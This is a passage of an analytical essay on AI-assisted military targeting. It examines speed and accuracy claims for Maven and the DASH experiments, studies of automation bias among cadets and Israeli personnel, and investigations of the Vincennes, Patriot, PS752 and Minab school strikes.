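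The corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that fired live rounds at practice targets. In the first round, in 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open at an Army base, and a Marine missile system then hit it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. By August 2024, after at least ten rounds, it took less than one minute, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill. Data moved much faster, but Army Times doesn't say how much human review that minute includes, or whether the later targets were harder to find than the inflatable tank.

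The headcounts may not be comparable either. Probasco compares the roughly 20 people in the corps's cell with more than 2,000 staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted", a word that suggests the larger number includes supporting staff. But the 20 also had support, since at least 21 companies worked on Maven and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. If 40 such helpers were counted, the advantage would fall from 100 to one to about 33 to one, which is still impressive.

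More seriously, neither paper reports how many wrong targets the two cells selected or how carefully anyone reviewed their selections. The claim as published could still be true if the smaller cell kept up with the 2003 cell while making twice as many mistakes. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy trying to hide.

In 2024, Army leaders wanted to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, where a decision means either choosing or dismissing a target. At that rate, 20 people working without a break could spend 72 seconds on each decision if one person made it, or 36 seconds each if two had to agree. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the head of the agency then overseeing Maven said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Those are recommendations rather than decisions, and if 20 people had to judge them all, they would still have the same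 72 seconds for each.

### The published accuracy figures

Press reports in 2024 said Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions.

The less accurate system can still be worth using because it is so much faster. Suppose an analyst examines 50 images an hour and the software examines 1,000. At the 2024 accuracy rates, the analyst gets 42 right and 8 wrong, while the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong. A commander short of targets may welcome the 600. But the software doesn't identify which 400 are wrong, and an analyst would need 20 hours to recheck all 1,000 at 50 an hour.

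Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed when the weather made the algorithms less accurate. Probasco reports that they worked with the developers on improvements and sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This is good evidence that users don't always defer to the algorithms. But the soldiers could respond only because they could tell that accuracy had fallen, which gets harder as people look at fewer of the images themselves.

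Maven may be much more accurate now than the 2024 percentages suggest. The corps and its contractors revised the software in 90-day cycles, so if they kept to that schedule, about ten versions have followed. The Pentagon's recent public claims don't settle the matter, because they don't cover how often the software was right. At the September 2026 conference that Harper covered, one official cited the number of users and Stanley cited the number of targets struck in Iran.

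### Project Convergence and DASH

The Army's Project Convergence exercises tested how fast data could get from a sensor to a weapon. After the first exercise, in Arizona in 2020, Army officials said they had cut the time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The 20-second figure doesn't show whether a commander took time to check the target. Adding a two-minute check would bring the total to two minutes and 20 seconds, still far below the original 20 minutes.

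The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compared people and software on similar problems. They began in April 2025, and each round runs for two weeks in Las Vegas. Developers watch military crews work without help, then build and adjust tools for them. Six companies and one Air Force team took part in both the second and third rounds. In May 2026, a larger experiment, MASH, combined tools from the earlier rounds.

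| Experiment | Task | Crews without the tools | With the tools | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to a target | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options | "On par" with crews; one tool at 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a course of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | Best tool 97% valid, crews 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Several linked planning steps | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | Analysis still under way in July 2026 |

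The DASH 2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, interviewed in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it proposed weapons with infrared seekers when clouds would have blinded the seekers. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It reports 30 times as many options as crews produced alone, while Claude's numbers give about three times as many. It also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

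Nobody can use 300 solutions to one problem. Reviewing all 6,000 at just ten seconds each would take an officer almost 17 hours. If 70% were valid, the officer would have to find the 1,800 bad ones. In practice, software would have to rank the options and show the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the total. The eight seconds also exclude the officer's review. Claude expects that a person will have to check viability "for the foreseeable future", so the fair comparison is between 16 minutes and eight seconds plus the time for that check.

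The most striking result is from DASH 3, where the best tool's plans were valid 97% of the time, about twice the crews' rate (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. The crews were also slower, so if the results carried over to real operations, refusing to use the software would be hard to defend.

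There are good reasons to doubt that the software's advantage over human crews would carry over to real operations. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, listed several in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put the crews under time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Crews got about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and often forgot what they had read, while the winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could process. Weather had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, but in this experiment it appeared only when organisers manually announced an airfield closure or a delay.

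The comparison also sets the best of several tools, at 97%, against typical human performance, at 48%. Henley gives neither the average for all the tools nor the score of the best crew. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can help inexperienced planners with an unfamiliar problem and clean data. It is much weaker evidence about an experienced crew working on its usual network, and it provides almost no evidence about whether the target in the plan has been identified correctly.

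### More checking or more targets

If a planning tool saves 18 minutes, the commander can have the crew use that time to check the target or to move on to the next one.

Suppose a crew needs 19 minutes to plan an attack and one minute to review the plan, so it handles three targets an hour. One plan in ten is wrong. A one-minute review catches half of the wrong plans, and a 19-minute review catches 90%. Now the crew gets a tool that plans an attack in one minute and is wrong just as often.

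| What the crew does | Targets reviewed per hour | Review time per target | Wrong attacks in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the tool | 3 | 1 minute | 1.5 |
| Uses the tool and checks longer | 3 | 19 minutes | 0.3 |
| Uses the tool and reviews more targets | 30 | 1 minute | 15 |

The numbers are invented. The last two rows describe the same tool, but one has 50 times as many wrong attacks as the other. An exercise report that planning became 19 times faster would fit either row, so we can't tell from the figures militaries usually publish whether a kill web makes targeting more or less careful.

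MASH provides rare evidence of how people use the time a tool saves. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure*, EIN Presswire's copy of the Air Force's release, Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and with the tool completed five or six in the same time. That is about ten minutes each, so the team used the saved time for more taskings, though some of the gain may come from a week's practice. This is one officer's account of one experiment, and the team may not have had the option of checking for longer. Another participant, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, argues in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a well-designed tool frees up an operator's mental capacity, which could in principle go into checking instead.

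The incentives favour striking more targets. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, the corps's commander, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and officials now present the number of targets struck as proof that Maven works. Catching a mistake does not raise that number. Ammunition supply could limit this incentive, since a battery with 20 rockets left gains little from 1,000 recommendations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out quickly, but their remedy is to use AI to speed up resupply too.

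### When minutes matter

Speed matters most against targets that move or are about to hit. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second arrives two minutes after a radar detects it 30 kilometres away, so a crew cannot spend 16 minutes choosing an interceptor. A crew that takes 16 minutes to choose a weapon will also miss a rocket launcher that fires at a town and drives off five minutes later. If software makes the choice in eight seconds and the missile fired at the launcher takes two minutes to reach it, a person has almost three minutes to check the target.

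Speed can also make an attack more accurate, because the information is fresher. A road that was empty in the drone's last picture may be full of civilians 16 minutes later. A slow process is also not necessarily a careful one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures.

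These arguments don't extend to every target on the list. A factory can't move, and an extra hour of checking usually does little harm. The school in Minab was a fixed building that had long been in civilian use. Commanders sometimes have reasons to strike fixed targets quickly. A radar site may soon guide missiles at their pilots, and Klare reports that US officials credit Maven's speed with keeping Iranian forces from recovering between strikes. But these reasons apply to particular targets and don't justify giving every building on a list the same few seconds. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that under such pressure human approval "could end up just being a mere formality".

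Exercises can't establish how people would behave in those few seconds during a war. A two-week experiment doesn't reproduce the fatigue of a third month of night shifts, and nobody dies if a participant approves the wrong plan. Practice ranges also have far fewer civilians and tractors that could be mistaken for targets than a real road does. A wartime opponent who has studied the software for a year may know how to fool it.

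In an exercise, unlike in a war, the organisers know what every object is. They could park school buses among the tanks, leave a clinic listed in the database as a headquarters, and count how many of these the crew attacks. They could also record how many seconds each person spends on each target. Running the same exercise once with a limit on the number of targets and once without would show how the crew uses the time it saves.

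## Experiments on how far people trust machine advice

Controlled experiments can show how often people accept a wrong recommendation, because the researchers decide in advance which advice is wrong and count how many people follow it. Published exercise results don't show this.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistakes, which researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer who approves a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank makes an error of commission. If the software fails to detect a rocket launcher behind a barn, an officer who looks only at flagged objects will make an error of omission by missing it too. It is also an error of omission to overlook a clinic that nobody entered in the list of protected sites because the officer takes the blank spot on the map as proof that nothing is there.

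### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. The taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail distinguished the two.

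Each participant began with five practice pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten harder pictures followed, with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

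People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined experience, familiarity and two quiz questions. The estimated rate was 20% for people with no background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the corresponding rates were 19%, 29% and 22%.

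Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Someone who has read a few articles about AI may know that it can recognise aircraft, but not that a shadow across the wing can cause it to misidentify one. People who know nothing about AI are more likely to distrust it, and experts know when to check its output.

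The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because it counts every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who corrects a mistake after good advice is using the AI well. Many participants also needed help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, and guessing between the two possible answers would have averaged 2.5.

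Few participants had enough AI background to show what happens at the top of the scale. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86. The 16% seems to be what the published coefficients give for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the same formula gives between 19% and 20%, about the same as for people with no AI background.

The accuracy results support the theory better. Among people who had done badly during practice, accurate use of the AI's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice.

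### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny bonus on their course grade. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

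The measure of automation bias covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds.

Kahn and colleagues then ran a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It gives rates about twice as high, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, mainly because the denominator is different. The lower percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The regression uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. About half of the advice was wrong, so this roughly halves the denominator. For civilians, 143 errors in about 796 rounds is 18%, and for cadets, 20 errors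 in about 258 rounds is 8%.

Even the higher rates probably understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because it could mislead only participants whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. (With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the expected number is 1,560.) The practice scores, 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, allow a rough correction.

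| Rounds counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row divides the row above it by the practice scores. The true rates are lower than shown if practice improved people's performance in the timed rounds, and higher if the time limit hurt it. This row comes closest to the case that matters most in a kill web, where an officer correctly recognises a tractor and then sees the word "tank" on the screen.

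The 45% figure for rejected advice has a similar problem. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds equals about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The figure therefore seems to include many rounds in which the participant was already right, the AI agreed, and the participant kept the same answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

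The groups could also differ even if their percentages are equal. Suppose each group receives right advice 100 times and keeps its first answer 90 times. If the cadets' first answers were right 80 times and the civilians' 60 times, the cadets corrected 10 of their 20 mistakes and the civilians only 10 of their 40. The cadets would then have accepted useful advice twice as often, even though both groups would be counted as rejecting right advice 90 times. Kahn and colleagues suggest that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice, but their data aren't enough to tell whether this is true.

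Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have made fewer errors because West Point teaches all of them about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than humans. They also responded to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which was a more useful clue than whether it was a human or an AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

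But in the regression, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets may explain the gap. Perhaps they tried harder because the director of their own course, rather than a polling company, invited them. The researchers had also surveyed the civilians in 2022, three years before the cadets, though Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. The cadets made only 20 of these errors, so the data fit any rate between about 4% and 12%.

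### Approving a strike

In two experiments, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a harder decision than those in a survey about aircraft silhouettes, because participants had to imagine that someone might die. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the experiments in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to have participants assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts.

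Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no automation bias, although many legal scholars had expected officers to defer to the machine. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also gives the direction of the gap but not its size, so it is unclear how much it matters.

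A comparison between two sources of advice shows which one people trust more, but not whether they trust either one too much. Suppose half of the strikes proposed by each source are sound, and participants approve 80% of the human officers' proposals and 70% of the software's. They trust the software less, but at least 20 of every 70 software proposals they approve are unsound.

Officers may be reluctant to follow the software because it is less reliable, not because of algorithm aversion. According to the 2024 press reports, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts. An officer who knew this would be right to want more evidence from the software than from an analyst, especially with civilians nearby.

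When Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the two sources disappeared. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "explainable AI" features, which show the basis for a recommendation, reduce aversion to the machine's advice and lead people to evaluate it more thoughtfully.

More approvals are an improvement only if the additional strikes are sound, and a good explanation should also make people less likely to approve unsound ones. If the screen shows that the only photograph of a building is six years old, the officer has a reason to refuse. But a list of two phone calls and a trip past a barracks may only make a weak recommendation look better researched. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort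 can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, and designs that make people verify the output work best.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports an Australian experiment in which participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes and chose whether to shoot. They made some choices with the help of Athena AI, a commercial program that labels objects in the picture with terms such as "vehicle" or "person", and others without it. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect, good or bad. The researchers conclude that both the alarm and the optimism about such software may be premature.

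One would expect this result if the label adds nothing. A soldier who can plainly see a man with a rifle learns little from the word "person" above the man's head. The result is much less informative about a commander forty kilometres away who sees only a symbol on a map.

Surveys also suggest that soldiers are cautious about AI. Paul Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which respondents judged descriptions whose features varied at random, so that he could estimate how much each feature mattered. He and Robert Sparrow had earlier surveyed cadets. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that people trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how to use and supervise it. However, questionnaires are weak evidence of how the same people would act on a night shift after hundreds of recommendations.

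### Reliable software gets less checking

More accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people see less need to check an aid that rarely fails. An officer who has found 500 labels in a row correct may not check the next one carefully, but she will keep checking if the software goes wrong whenever it rains.

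This doesn't mean that an army should prefer bad software. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share that people catch | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is often wrong and people check it | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Software is rarely wrong and people check much less | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| The same people after the enemy brings in decoys | 100 | 20% | 80 |

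The better software leads to fewer wrong approvals on a normal day, even though people catch a much smaller share of its mistakes. It becomes dangerous when its accuracy drops and nobody notices. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon could see when bad weather was making Maven less accurate, but an effective decoy is hard to recognize.

The West Point experiment couldn't measure this effect because the cadets had no chance to get used to an adviser that had been right for three months. About half of the advice was wrong, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes.

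### From a survey to an operations room

In both aircraft experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. In a kill web, the officer usually sees an object only after the software has labelled it. People tend to stick with an answer they have given, so the experiments probably underestimate how often an officer would go along with a wrong label. If so, asking officers for their own judgement before showing them the label might be a simple safeguard.

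The experiments also didn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software didn't flag it. Participants couldn't revise their answers in the rounds without a recommendation, so the researchers couldn't compare the effect of no alert with the effect of an alert. In an operations room, the software flags nothing on most of the map. Targets that the detector misses never appear on the list of recommendations, so an officer who judges every item on the list correctly will still miss them. Researchers could measure these errors by showing people a whole scene in which the software has flagged some objects and missed others, then counting how many of the missed ones people find.

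The aircraft test put people under mild time pressure. In its second half, when they had less time and saw fewer features, they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Switching can be sensible when the picture doesn't contain the answer, but the increase suggests that people rely more on the machine as their own view gets worse, as an officer's does under jamming. The Australian result fits this pattern, since people who could see clearly paid little attention to the labels.

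Fatigue probably has the same effect, though none of these experiments tested it. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey is probably less tired than a watch officer in the tenth hour of a shift. The watch officer also has more experience, which could help or hurt. She may know that a certain radar confuses lorries with launchers, or she may have approved so many correct recommendations that she has stopped checking them. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and mid-career officers.

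Neither the cadets nor the civilians had a superior waiting for an answer. A watch officer may have to explain a launcher's escape after rejecting a recommendation, or a family's death after approving one. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make officers more reluctant to approve a strike. A headquarters that measures success by the number of targets struck gives them an incentive to approve it.

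The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which soldiers take less care because they can blame the software if something goes wrong. It also mentions Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. A short survey can't detect a skill that fades over years, and respondents who face no blame for a wrong answer have no need to shift blame onto a machine.

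The most transferable finding, then, is the difference between people who can check the advice and people who can't. The percentages don't transfer, so if a network produces 100 wrong recommendations a day, the cadets' 8.3% doesn't mean that officers would approve eight of them.

### When the organisation trusts the software more than its members do

An army can rely too much on a system even if none of its officers has automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standard operating procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The senior officers who wrote the procedures are then at fault.

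Suppose a headquarters receives 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift. A proper check takes ten minutes, so six officers can check 360. For the remaining 240, standing orders say to approve anything the software rates at 90% confidence or higher, and all of them qualify. If only 70% of these are correct, the headquarters approves 72 wrong targets. This could happen even if all six officers distrust the software and say so, so a psychologist who tested them individually would not detect the problem.

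The same thing can happen when everyone trusts a colleague. An analyst forwards a target because two sensors seem to confirm it independently. The lawyer assumes that the analyst has identified the building and considers only whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The commander sees two signatures and approves. None of the three has checked the database entry that the software used to label the building, so an outdated entry like the one in accounts of the Minab strike could get past them all.

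In the Israeli experiment, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from a machine. This suggests a further risk in a working headquarters, where an officer may agree with the software's recommendation and pass it on under his own name. The commander then sees human intelligence and may not apply the extra caution that people apply to machines. None of the experiments described here tested this, but it would be easy to test by giving commanders the same recommendation with and without a note on where it came from.

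Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* likewise argues that AI's effectiveness depends on how organisations use it. Because military problems are often ambiguous and reliable data is scarce, it expects AI to increase the need for people who can decide which data to collect and which predictions to make. On this view, the story of twenty soldiers replacing two thousand is not a good reason for an army to cut its staff.

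Scale can change what an army does even if every approval is correct. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful military targets but doesn't require them, and part of the restraint in past wars came from not having enough targets on the list. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit and so allows far more destruction without any formal breach of the law. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without the software. Ammunition and launchers also limit how many of the 18,000 targets an army can attack. Still, the argument doesn't depend on automation bias, so the finding that Israeli personnel distrusted the machine doesn't refute it.

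To study organisations, Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams. Researchers could give an analyst, a lawyer and a commander a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, then repeat the test with comparable teams under stricter orders or with three times as many recommendations per hour. If the teams under more pressure approved more wrong targets, but their members did as well as those of the other teams when tested alone, the orders or the workload would be the cause.

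## Accident investigations, from the Vincennes to the Minab school

Accident investigations show how people treat a machine's output when they are using real missiles. The crews have had months to form habits, and investigators can sometimes compare the crews' memories with the computer records. Three of the best-documented cases come from air defence, where people had between ten seconds and four minutes to decide. The fourth is the destruction of a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, where the target was a building that had stood in the same place for years.

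### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, had the right data. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the computer tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending and speeding up as it approached. Captain Will Rogers, who was also directing the fight with the gunboats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

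The error probably began when an operator picked up a military identification code, most likely from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner. Fogarty concluded that once the crew had labeled the airliner an "F-14", a key crew member unconsciously distorted later data to fit the label. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain had not been negligent, given what his crew told him.

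A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. The available data therefore allowed a correct decision, at least for a captain who wasn't in a gun battle. Even if the system on the Vincennes worked as designed, the design had a weakness. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to read a series of numbers on a small display and work out whether they were rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the main screens.

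Some later analysts suspect that the network contributed to the crew's mistaken reports that the airliner was descending. It had replaced the airliner's first track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border trusted their system's wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The British defence ministry's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's flight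 path fitted the rules. The jet didn't answer the battery's identification challenge, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to respond, thought a missile was coming at them, and fired in self-defence.

The board wrote that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare their picture with anyone else's.

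On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot crews engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny rate of misclassification could produce more false missiles than real ones.

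The panel added that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises. The Army therefore had reason before the war to trust the system less. The crew are harder to blame for trusting it too much during that one minute, because they had a missile symbol, an unanswered challenge and almost nothing to check them against.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

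In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but left its airspace open to airliners. Near Tehran, a Revolutionary Guard crew had moved a Tor, a vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles, and failed to realign it with north.

According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, this left the vehicle's bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. The one-degree misalignment in the earlier example shifted the apparent position of a vehicle ten kilometres away by about 200 metres. At the same distance, a 100-degree error shifts an aircraft's apparent position by about 15 kilometres. Flight 752 was climbing away from Tehran's main airport, but to the vehicle's crew it seemed to be flying towards the capital from the southwest.

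The operator tried to report the target, but his message never reached the coordination centre. A Guard general said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He fired twice, about half a minute apart, and all 176 people on board died. Iran's report concluded that he had broken the rules, which required an operator who could not reach the centre to hold fire. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. But it blamed senior officials too, above all for not closing the airspace, and criticised Iran's report for explaining so little.

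A better network might have prevented this accident. A comparison with civil radar would have exposed the misaligned bearings, and a working link would have let the coordination centre tell the operator to hold fire. A better network might also have saved the Tornado, since the battery that shot it down was largely cut off too. Both cases support the engineers who want every unit connected.

Holding fire is also dangerous, because an air-defence crew under heavy attack can't assume that every aircraft that fails to answer a challenge is a lost airliner. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Army's report, says that no radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded. A loudspeaker had announced "all clear"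 at about 9:38, and the soldiers had left their bunkers and taken off their helmets. The drone hit them about 20 minutes later. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the same report describes the attack in the war's opening hours as the heaviest sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and when the news reached the school, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, drove off and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

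Counts of the dead differ. According to the AP, Airwars established the names of 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission also counted 157. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March. The AP reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168, but The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that they gave 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. The figure of 157 is the firmest because it comes from a list of names.

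Even the number of missiles is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis, reports three strikes on the compound. The AP could not verify how many hit the school. The number matters because Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and that the second hit the room. If someone could have seen the result of the first strike in time to stop the next, those pupils might have been saved.

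The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the US military's main target database, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign.

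At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a later Los Angeles Times report, explains why such notes can disappear. The target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, Congress's audit office pointed to long-standing deficiencies. Several people reviewed the building over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

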